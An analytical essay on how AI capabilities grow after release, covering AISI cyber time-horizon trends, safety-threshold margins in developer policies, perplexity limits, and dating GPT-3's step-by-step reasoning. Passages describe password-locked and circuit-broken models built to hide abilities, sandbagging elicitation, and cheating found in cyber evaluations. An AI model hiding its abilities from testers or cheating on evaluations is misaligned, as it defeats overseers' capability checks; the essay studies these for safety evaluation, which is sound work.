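AISI based its 4.7-month estimate on tests limited to 2.5 million tokens per task. It acknowledged that this limit and its simple scaffold lowered success rates and understated what models could do, but it kept the limit to compare models over time. Without the limit, the newest models passed so many tasks that AISI could not calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

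In July, AISI estimated the trend at both budgets using only models from the past year, and found it was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling times in days.

| Models in the trend | Tokens per task | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Since late 2024, estimated in February 2026 | 2.5 million | 4.7 months |
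| Past year, estimated in July 2026 | 2.5 million | 67–91 days (2.2–3.0 months) |
| Past year, estimated in July 2026 | 50 million | 40–50 days (1.3–1.6 months) |

Only the last two rows show the effect of the budget. The fall from 4.7 months to under 3 came with a later set of models at the same token limit, so comparing 4.7 months with 40–50 days would overstate the budget's effect.

For the best models in July, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI's March tests found that older models also gained from larger budgets, though less than newer ones. Projecting the July estimates back a year understates the older models' gain. If the doubling times were 80 days at the smaller budget and 50 days at the larger, the projected horizon would be about 5 minutes at either budget, which would mean that extra tokens didn't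 help.

The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours and only six take 8 hours or more. AISI obtained it with a statistical method that makes extreme estimates less extreme, so the figure depends partly on the strength of that adjustment. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Any cheating that testers missed could inflate success rates.

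The name Mythos Preview, like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, referred to two sets of weights. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April that the model completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens. A newer checkpoint later succeeded in 6 of 10 and completed a second simulated network that the earlier one had never finished. Ten attempts are too few to be sure of the difference on The Last Ones, but any real improvement comes from the new weights.

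AISI's blog lists no newer estimate of cyber doubling times between July and late November. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described results on a harder simulated network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network's designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately planted a way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs at a median cost of $168, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

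The result shows a large advance between models, but one network is not enough to estimate a doubling time. AISI had left its earlier simulated networks out of the horizon estimates because it had only two. Sol's failures also do not show that its weights would be insufficient for the network at every budget, since no model could complete The Last Ones either until AISI allowed enough tokens.

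## Safety thresholds and the allowance for later gains

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer must protect a model more strongly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on July 8, has four thresholds. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For models at that level, Anthropic's plan includes filtering dangerous requests, rewarding people who find ways around the filters, and protecting the weights from theft.

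A developer's finding that a model is below a threshold applies only to the weights as tested with a particular scaffold and inference budget. The same weights can exceed the threshold months later if someone writes a better scaffold.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on cost as well as ability. A model can reach it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. If a model could do the work at eight times their cost, a scaffold that halved its token use would bring that down to four times, and the same weights would cross the threshold. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the choice of scaffold made a difference of that size to one model's token use.

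### How much room a model needs

A developer who wants a test result to stay valid until the next test needs the following condition to hold:

m + g × T + e < θ

Here m is the model's measured ability, g is the expected post-release gain per year, T is the number of years until the next test, e is an allowance for error, and θ is the threshold, all in logits except T. The margin is the distance between m and θ.

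Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate on a set of dangerous tasks, and a new model scores 31%, 0.8 logits below it. If post-release gains are 0.5 logits a year, the invented rate used earlier, the model will score about 37% after six months and 43% after a year. It will reach the threshold after 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 years. A developer who retests every six months needs a margin of only 0.25 logits for these gains, plus the allowance for error.

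The allowance for error can easily exceed the allowance for gains. With 100 independent tasks and a score of 31%, chance alone produces a standard error of about 0.22 logits. To be 95% confident that the model's true ability is no higher than assumed, the tester must allow 1.645 times that, or 0.36 logits. That leaves 0.44 logits, which post-release gains would use up in about 11 months instead of 19.

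Good testing practice can make this problem worse. Testers can't rely on a score if they tuned the prompt on the same questions. *Best Practice*, 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), therefore recommends separate sets of tasks. Testers first explore with a handful of tasks, then tune prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the set, and report results only from the remaining 20% to 30%.

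If only 25 of the 100 tasks remain for the final test, the allowance for chance doubles to 0.71 logits, and about two months of gains would use up the rest of the margin. A larger set of tasks would fix this. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks usually matters more.

The network defines elicitation as bringing out a model's abilities to the level the test's purpose requires, which need not be the model's best possible performance. It asks testers to record every setting they tried, the company that served the model, and whether safeguards were on. But its guidance doesn't cover tests of agents, where scaffolds matter most, or how to interpret results, so it gives no rule for how far below a threshold a score should be.

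METR's 2024 guidelines go further by having testers start with the best scaffold they have and then sort the remaining failures. If a failure has an easy and general fix, such as when a model refuses a task or submits an unchecked answer with plenty of tokens left, testers fix it or count the attempt as a success. If there is no obvious fix, they make a serious effort to fix the problem on separate practice tasks and count any failures in the final test as failures. If a fix helps on one kind of task but hurts on another, testers can choose either treatment.

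The testers then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and that their safety margin covers what more elicitation, scale and time might add. METR let the testers choose the size of the margin but proposed two later checks: having another team try to beat the score, and comparing the projected performance with what people eventually got from the model. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and described its recommendations as informed guesses.

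Claude Opus 4.5's results on CORE-Bench show why the first check is useful. The model scored 42% in the original test and 78% in a scaffold that the testers had not tried, a rise of 1.6 logits, or twice the margin in the example. The better scaffold was based on Claude Code, which already existed at the time of the original test, so most of the rise belongs in e, the error in the first measurement, rather than in g. Testing more often with the original scaffold would not have revealed this error.

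### Anthropic's rules from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic once had numerical rules for both margins and retesting, and its changelog records how it loosened them.

| Period | Elicitation | Margin | When to reassess |
|---|---|---|---|
| From September 2023 | 1% of compute | A sixfold buffer | Every three months |
| From October 2024 | Match the effort expected of attackers | "Sufficiently far" from the threshold | After a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of post-training enhancements |
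| From February 2026 | No stated standard | None stated | A risk report every three to six months, and sooner for some models |

Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. A developer that triples its compute and makes its algorithms three times as efficient raises its effective compute ninefold. The six-month rule covered improvements that don't require a larger training run, so time still counted toward the six months even if Anthropic trained nothing bigger.

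In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as step-by-step prompting or choosing the best of several answers. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer because it could not confidently predict a buffer with its methods. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal.

Whether a missing technique could have used up the buffer depends on which estimate of its value is right. Davidson and colleagues first estimated the gain from step-by-step prompting at over 9, which exceeds a sixfold buffer. Their later estimates, mostly between 1.2 and 2, would have left most of the buffer intact.

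Anthropic said it loosened the rules because testing every three months had pushed its staff to test often instead of testing well, and because new research could make a prescribed method obsolete. It still aimed to set a precise buffer, but thought the science of evaluation was too immature to do so.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) changed what the company commits to do at a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

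Anthropic's policy requires its periodic risk reports to cover every model it offers to the public, including old ones. If gains are steady, a report every six months is frequent enough to catch them with a modest margin. But the policy lets Anthropic decide whether to retest old models in new scaffolds, and a report that reused the original scores would miss the gains.

A better scaffold for a public model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed would not normally trigger a new analysis before the next report. The two triggers for an earlier analysis are the public release of a model significantly more capable than those already analysed, and a finding that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks than those models do. A new scaffold might lead to such a finding about an internal model that Anthropic has not yet analysed publicly.

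### Other companies and the law

By late 2025, twelve companies had published policies of this kind, under names such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

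Companies did especially poorly on analysing and evaluating risk, the category that covers how they set thresholds, with a median score of 17%. A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve made on each criterion would have scored only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and without that definition nobody can work out how large a margin should be.

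Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. They also point out that better scaffolding can call for new safeguards even when the model has not changed. Their scores reflect what companies wrote down, so a company may do better or worse in practice. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so the 34% does not describe its current policy.

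California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine may discourage companies from stating a numerical margin, since outsiders can check a number more easily than a promise to stay "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets stated criteria. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the code also requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. External validity means that test results carry over to real conditions. If people later use a much better scaffold than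 the testers did, the old results no longer carry over, even if the test was sound at release.

### Choosing the size of the margin

A margin that is too small leaves a dangerous model without adequate protection, while one that is too large burdens models that would never have crossed the threshold. Let H be the harm from failing to protect a dangerous model, C the cost of protecting a harmless one, and p the chance that a model crosses the threshold before the next test. Protection is worthwhile if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, or

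p > C / (C + H)

If the harm is 9 times the cost, the developer should add protection once p exceeds 10%. If it is 99 times the cost, the threshold is 1%.

Suppose the developer expects a gain of 0.25 logits before the next test, and the combined uncertainty about the gain and the measurement is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4 logits. The 10% limit requires a margin of 0.76 logits, and the 1% limit requires 1.18. The model in the earlier example, 0.8 logits below the threshold, passes under the 10% limit but fails under the 1% limit.

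In the earlier invented example, new models improved by 1.2 logits a year at release, so the stricter rule's extra 0.42 logits would bring the restrictions forward by about four months. During those months, users would lose access to some models that would have remained below the threshold. If strict rules bind only careful developers, the delay may also let others take the lead, which is Anthropic's objection to acting alone.

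Better measurement would ease the conflict. If testers halved the uncertainty to 0.2 logits, the 1% rule would need a margin of 0.72 logits, less than the looser rule needs now. Advocates of large margins can reasonably reply that nobody yet knows the uncertainty this well, and that a single new scaffold can produce a larger gain than expected under a normal distribution. The case for a small margin is strongest when a developer tests often, uses the best current scaffolds, and can still restrict the model after release.

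### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot restrict the model afterwards. People can download copies, remove the safeguards, and run the model on private machines where nobody can monitor it. A failed retest would not get the weights back, so gains made after the next test date also matter, and T becomes the whole period in which anyone might use the weights.

If gains continue indefinitely at 0.5 logits a year, a larger margin only delays when the model crosses the threshold. But gains from a fixed set of weights probably diminish. If the model gains 0.5 logits in the first year and each later gain is half the previous year's, the total approaches 1 logit. A margin of 0.8 logits would then fail in the third year, while a margin of 1 logit plus an allowance for error would be enough. Nobody has measured old models for long enough to know which pattern is closer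 to the truth.

Stolen weights raise the same problem, so Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations for the more dangerous thresholds include protection against people who steal or modify a model's weights.

AISI's mid-2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released from January to September 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on 70 short cyber tasks. On longer attacks on simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

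The range is a poorer fit for DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other model that AISI tested. It was about 5 months behind on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out 7 months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even then. So its lag on long attacks was more than 7 months.

AISI made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance and says its results probably underestimate them slightly. It also gave every model the same number of tokens, although their prices differ. A run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Claude run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model. The extra attempts could matter at steps where success is unlikely, though not at steps the model can never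 complete.

The lag gives defenders time to prepare, but it measures when new open models arrive, not how much old ones improve. Suppose the best new closed model is 0.8 logits below a threshold and open models trail by six months. At the invented rates from earlier, new closed models will reach the threshold in 8 months and new open models in 14. Today's best open weights start 1.4 logits below it and improve by 0.5 logits a year, so they will cross it in about 34 months.

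By then, better open models would have been available for well over a year, so the old weights would add little danger. This is a fair argument against large margins for models far behind the frontier, but it fails if developers or governments block the release of open models that reach the threshold. The most capable open weights would then be those released just below the threshold, and a model released only 0.1 logits below would cross it in about ten weeks. A rule meant to keep an ability out of openly available models would therefore need a margin, even if rules for closed models did not.

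### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a measure that doesn't depend on scaffolds at all. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued on November 22 that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training and before any later training. It comes from the loss:

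loss = −(1 / N) × sum over all N tokens of ln p(i)

perplexity = e^loss

Here p(i) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Better prediction means a lower loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on internal code that OpenAI had kept out of training. Models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 47%.

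Developers would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone.

A limit on loss avoids much of the trouble with elicitation, because nobody has to find the best prompt or scaffold. The loss of a given set of weights on a given text also stays the same when the tools around the model improve, so it cannot reflect gains made after release. A model could stay within the limit for years while better scaffolds pushed it past a threshold for dangerous ability.

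Pachocki describes most methods other than pre-training as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pre-training produces. If later training and scaffolds only elicit abilities the base model already has, its loss may indicate how capable they can make it. If they also create new abilities, as some of the reinforcement-learning experiments described earlier suggest, a model can become more capable than its loss implies. Even if they only elicit existing abilities, a safe limit would have to allow for elicitation methods that nobody has tried yet.

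OpenAI's history suggests how large that allowance might have to be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the published curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The larger GPT-4.5, released between them, scored about as well as the later GPT-5.5. A limit set between these two levels would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5.2. The curve may be somewhat distorted, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer after GPT-4 and had little unseen text for the test.

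Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 and published Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that it leaves out reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points to GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

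Kaplan also warns that a limit on pre-training would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Lorica, summarising the reply, notes that developers could also use the delay to find better training methods.

Losses are also hard to compare between developers, because each developer measures loss on its own private code and divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 225. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200 longer ones, their losses per token are 0.90 and about 1.13. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, but developers would still need to test on the same text.

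A developer might also raise its model's perplexity on purpose. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter, yet it could be as capable as any other model.

Ivanov analysed 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to estimate how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its base model's perplexity, adjusted for differences in tokens. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%, so a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

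The result may not hold for closed models, or if developers put all their effort into what the limit does not restrict. The 6.9 points also come mostly from newly trained checkpoints built on base models of similar quality, so they are not a post-release gain. Improvements to old checkpoints would add to the 6.9 points.

Supporters don't need perplexity to be a complete measure. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric to track and set limits around, and a colleague at METR thought it much better than compute alone, because compute doesn't reflect efficiency gains. Ivanov points out that halving the pace of progress could be worthwhile in itself. But the proposal's "other measurements" would have to cover reinforcement learning, scaffolds and inference budgets, and any limit based on those measurements would again need a margin for later gains.

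## GPT-3 and step-by-step prompting: dating an ability found after release

The best-known case of an ability found after release is step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI described in May 2020. In January 2022, researchers at Google reported that large models solved many more maths problems when the prompt showed them how to write out their working. That May, another group got a similar effect by adding the phrase "Let's think step by step". In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak concludes that for a year and a half a public model had been much more capable than anyone thought, and that developers may therefore be unable to measure a model's abilities reliably before release. This conclusion holds only if the 2020 weights had the ability, but most of the famous scores come from other models.

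OpenAI tested GPT-3's arithmetic from the start. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the model could reliably add two-digit numbers after seeing a few solved examples, but often failed at two-digit multiplication. The examples showed answers without intermediate steps, and GPT-3 answered the same way.

Gwern suggests in *NN Inner Monologue* that writing out the steps helps because a model like GPT-3 has no working memory except the text it has already written. When it answers at once, it has to guess the result of the whole calculation. People seldom write out their working in the texts that models learn from, so the model won't do it unprompted. Errors also compound across steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves a five-step problem 59% of the time (0.9^5), but at 99% per step it succeeds 95% of the time. A prompt that makes each step a little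 easier can therefore raise the final score a great deal.

### Which weights produced the scores

In *Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues worked mainly with LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. They wrote eight worked examples for the prompt. On MultiArith, a set of 600 school word problems, LaMDA's score rose from 7.6% to 45.0%. The gain disappeared when they replaced the working with a row of dots or put it after the answer, so the model needed to write the steps first.

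These results don't show what OpenAI's 2020 weights could do. But Wei and colleagues also tried their arithmetic prompts on davinci, the largest original GPT-3 model, and got results comparable to LaMDA's.

The most quoted figures come from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the "step by step" phrase. The phrase raised text-davinci-002's score on MultiArith from 17.7% to 78.7%. That model's training data ran to June 2021, so its weights cannot date from 2020. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* classes it as GPT-3.5. Kojima and colleagues also tested davinci, and their appendix allows a comparison of the two models.

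| Weights | Plain question | Eight examples, answers only | "Let's think step by step" | Eight examples with working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (original GPT-3) | 3.3% | 8.1% | 19.0% | 44.3% |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0% | 14.0% | 47.8% | 36.8% |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7% | 33.7% | 78.7% | 93.0% |

The original GPT-3 (davinci) had a hidden ability, though it was smaller than the well-known figures suggest. The step-by-step prompt added 16 points to davinci's score, compared with 61 for text-davinci-002. The gains are closer in logits, at 1.9 and 2.8. Worked examples helped davinci more, raising its score from 8.1% to 44.3%.

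These results also form a small crossed design of models and prompts. The score rises by 75 points from davinci with the plain question to text-davinci-002 with the phrase. The phrase alone adds 16 points and the newer weights alone add 14, so the other 45 appear only when the two are combined. Text-davinci-001 did better with the phrase than with the worked examples, while the other two models did better with the examples. This reversal is an interaction that no rescaling of the scores could remove.

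Memorised answers are unlikely to explain davinci's gain. MultiArith dates from 2015, so its problems may have been in GPT-3's training data. But memorised answers should also have helped without the step-by-step prompt, and davinci got only 3.3% of the problems right that way.

The identity of the weights is less certain. Kojima and colleagues queried davinci in April and May 2022, and the argument assumes that OpenAI had not changed the model behind that name. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, had already faced this problem with a smaller model, Curie. They scored 18.7 on a translation test for which OpenAI had reported 22.4, and suggested that OpenAI's service might have changed. The scores may also differ because they came from different models. Reynolds and McDonell took Curie to be the version with 13 billion parameters, but Kojima and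 colleagues list it at 6.7 billion, and OpenAI had reported 15.5 for the version of that size.

### Three meanings of "the capability existed"

Someone who says that GPT-3 could already reason step by step in 2020 may mean any of three things, each with its own date.

| Meaning | Date for step-by-step arithmetic in GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Some input would have produced it from the weights | By May 2020 |
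| People could have reached it with the tools and budget of the time | By May 2020 for OpenAI's staff, and by July 2020 for outsiders |
| Someone actually showed it | July 2020 informally, January 2022 on a benchmark |

The first two dates almost coincide because the method needed no new software and only a few more tokens per answer. With agents, they can be years apart. If an old model can finish a task only in a scaffold that nobody had written, or with a budget that nobody could afford, the ability was in the weights but out of reach. The second date also depends on the user's budget, so a laboratory may reach an ability long before a hobbyist with the same weights. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at large budgets indicate what well-resourced actors could do, while results at small budgets matter for misuse by people with less money.

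The third date depends on the standard of proof. Gwern says that users of OpenAI's service and of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, discovered the method in July 2020. They set up a fictional conversation in which a character worked through a sum one step at a time. Zachary Robertson's *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly* describes using AI Dungeon to get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers this way. One reader tried to repeat it and got a muddled answer, and Robertson replied that users had to keep correcting the model.

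Reynolds and McDonell introduced these experiments to the research literature in February 2021 and added their own prompt, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." They reported no benchmark score for it. Kojima and colleagues later measured 72.2% on MultiArith with that prompt, close to the 78.7% they got with their own phrase, but they again used text-davinci-002.

Matuschak's year and a half is therefore the time from GPT-3's release to published benchmark results, while enthusiasts found the method in about two months. A safety tester who read their forums in August 2020 would have known of the method, but would have had only anecdotes about how well it worked.

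### Why the first meaning needs a limit

The first meaning is too broad without a limit, because a model that can copy text will produce a correct proof if the prompt contains the proof. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) therefore accepts only "reasonable" prompts, which do not themselves supply the ability. In its example of translating French words, a prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but cannot include a French–English dictionary.

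For cases between these extremes, testers can run the same scaffold with a much weaker model. Three smaller versions of the original GPT-3 scored about 2% on MultiArith with the "step by step" phrase and at most 6.3% with the eight worked examples, so the prompts did not contain the answers. The data-retrieval scaffold in which seven models submitted identical records fails this check because it performed the task that was meant to distinguish the models.

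Robertson's demonstration is harder to judge because GPT-3 did the additions but Robertson supplied part of the method. Robertson guided GPT-3 towards splitting the job in two, then ran one copy to return the first number in the list and another to keep a running total. A reader commented that the most impressive demonstrations would tend to be the ones where the human's contribution was hardest to see.

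The number of attempts needs a limit too, because a model with unlimited attempts would eventually produce a correct answer to anything. The scaffold also has to select that answer without access to the answer key.

### A procedure for dating an ability

These definitions suggest the following procedure:

1. Define the ability as a set of tasks, a pass mark and an inference budget.
2. Collect archived weights of several vintages, and find out when the developer fixed each one.
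3. Run them all in the best scaffold available today, without access to the answers, and run a much weaker model in it as a check.
4. Take the date of the oldest weights that pass. The ability existed in the first sense no later than that.
5. For the second sense, repeat the test using only the tools and budget of the period. For the third, search the records for the first demonstration.

Step 4 gives a latest possible date because someone may later find a better scaffold that lets even older weights pass. Valid new results can only make the date earlier, because a failure shows only that one scaffold did not work.

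The date assigned to the ability can shift by a year or more depending on the pass mark. If the pass mark is 40% on MultiArith, the ability dates to 2020, because davinci scored 44.3% in Kojima and colleagues' results. If the pass mark is 50%, the oldest weights in the table that pass are text-davinci-002's.

Davinci might have passed 50% with a better method. Voting among 40 answers raised the score of Google's PaLM model on the same problems from 66.1% to 89.0%. But outsiders can no longer run this test on davinci through the services that once offered it. Microsoft scheduled its GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models to stop answering requests on June 14, 2024. OpenAI's *davinci-002* page describes a replacement for the original davinci with a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, so a success with the replacement could not date the ability to 2020. When old models become unavailable, the oldest remaining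 model that passes may be much newer than the first that could have passed, which would make the estimated date too late.

Using the release date instead of the date the weights were fixed also makes the estimate too late. Text-davinci-002's training data ended in June 2021, and Kojima and colleagues were using the model by April 2022, so its developer could have fixed the weights at any point in those ten months.

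Leaked answers cause the opposite error, making an ability appear older than it is. Testers can rule out leaks in training by using tasks written after the weights were fixed. GSM8K, a harder set of school maths problems from 2021, meets this condition for the original GPT-3. Testers still have to block web access to the answers.

### How often elicitation finds what is there

Failing to elicit an ability is stronger evidence that the weights lack it when the tester's methods usually find abilities that are present. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that an old model's weights have an ability. If the tester's methods detect an ability 80% of the time when it is present, a failure lowers that chance to 17%. If they detect it 30% of the time, a failure lowers the chance only to 41%.

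Researchers have tried to measure this success rate by hiding abilities on purpose. Greenblatt and colleagues trained a capable model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning the model without the password. Since they could use the password to check what the model could do, they knew how much remained hidden.

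Fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the ability on tasks with long answers, such as programming and maths. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Training on one type of problem also unlocked others, even some behind different passwords. When the researchers had no good examples but could grade the model's answers, reinforcement learning usually recovered most of the ability if the model's initial attempts were good enough.

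Fine-tuning worked less well with poor examples. Training the locked model on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised it above Llama 7B's level but did not restore its full ability, regardless of the number of examples. This matters when a model is better at a task than the people testing it, because they could not write good examples.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, which makes it harder to use for dating an ability. One example can hardly teach a model to program, so a large jump after one example is good evidence that the original weights had the ability. With thousands of examples, the evidence is weaker. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned LaMDA on 7,473 solved problems and reached 31.0% on GSM8K, with a calculator to do the arithmetic. Eight examples in the prompt gave 19.5%. The 11.5-point difference may reflect better elicitation, or LaMDA may have learned something new during fine-tuning.

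*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, compared fine-tuning with prompting and activation steering, which leave the weights unchanged. Activation steering changes the model's internal signals while it runs. The study also introduced models that were harder to unlock. Ordinary password-locking trains only the model's output, but the new method, circuit-breaking, also trained the model's internal representations to differ when the password was missing.

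On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, while steering failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning where possible, and found that combining methods helped. The programming result matters for dating abilities because a tester who had tried only prompts would have wrongly concluded that the ability was absent.

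Later work has looked for methods between the two. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) first supplies the opening words of the model's answer, which needs no training and recovers part of the hidden ability. It then compares the model's internal activity with and without those words to find the components that may be suppressing the ability.

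The high success rates may overstate how well the methods work. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that prompted and password-locked models have proved easy to unlock, so a method's success on them may be due more to the weak lock than to the method. Failures can also mislead, because training meant to hide an ability may have destroyed it.

GPT-3 also differs because its developers had not hidden anything. Its users had to discover a new way of working rather than undo a recent round of training. Greenblatt and colleagues also acknowledge that fine-tuning does not help testers estimate what a model could do with tools or in an agent scaffold. Most of the disputed gains now involve agents, for which nobody has a comparable success rate.

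### What backdating does to a trend

Suppose the longest task that the best model can do doubles every six months, as in the second column of this invented table. Researchers retest each set of weights a fixed time after its release.

| Weights | At release | Later, if every vintage doubles | Later, if newer vintages gain more |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 1 hour | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| July 2024 | 2 hours | 4 hours | 2.8 hours |
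| January 2025 | 4 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| July 2025 | 8 hours | 16 hours | 22.6 hours |
| Doubling time | 6 months | 6 months | 4 months |

If methods found after release double the length of task that models of every vintage can complete, then each ability existed one doubling time, or six months, before the first tests showed it. The date for four-hour tasks moves from January 2025 to July 2024. The growth rate stays the same, so a forecast of when weights will first be capable of month-long tasks should also move six months earlier.

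In the last column the gain rises by one doubling for each year of vintage, and the trend gets steeper:

1 / new doubling time = 1 / old doubling time + yearly rise in the gain

With times in years, 1 / 0.5 + 1 = 3 doublings a year, or one every four months. The one-hour date stays the same, the four-hour date moves four months earlier, and the eight-hour date moves six months earlier. Forecast dates for much longer tasks would move earlier by years.

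Both cases assume that researchers retest each model the same length of time after its release. If they retest every model on the same day, the trend looks too flat, because people have had the most time to find better ways of using the oldest models.

Whether prompting and other additions after release steepen or flatten the capability trend seems to depend on the period. In 2022, the "step by step" phrase did not help small models and helped text-davinci-002 more than davinci, which would steepen the trend. Once developers trained models to reason without being asked, the phrase helped new models less than old ones, which would flatten it. Larger inference budgets now seem to steepen the trend again in cyber tasks, where newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

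### Is there a large reserve in current models?

GPT-3 shows that a model can have a considerable unused ability at release. Whether today's models also have one is disputed, and the 2026 evidence supports both sides.

People who expect a large reserve of undiscovered capability can point out that finding more has taken little effort so far. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and describe their results as a lower bound on what such methods can achieve. Scores on several benchmarks were still rising at the largest budgets they tried. Zeng and colleagues' harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 13% to 95% without changing its weights. If outsiders can do this within months of a release, people with several years might find much more.

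One argument against generalizing from GPT-3 is that it was unusual. OpenAI had not trained it to follow instructions or answer questions, and almost nobody had experience of using such a model. Developers now employ people to find better ways of using their models and train the methods that work into the next weights, so easy gains should be scarcer. Consistent with this, neither Claude Code nor Codex clearly beat METR's own scaffolds. Larger budgets do not always help either. They barely changed scores on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, though the scaffold may partly explain this, and McFadyen and colleagues cite other studies in which longer runs made models perform worse.

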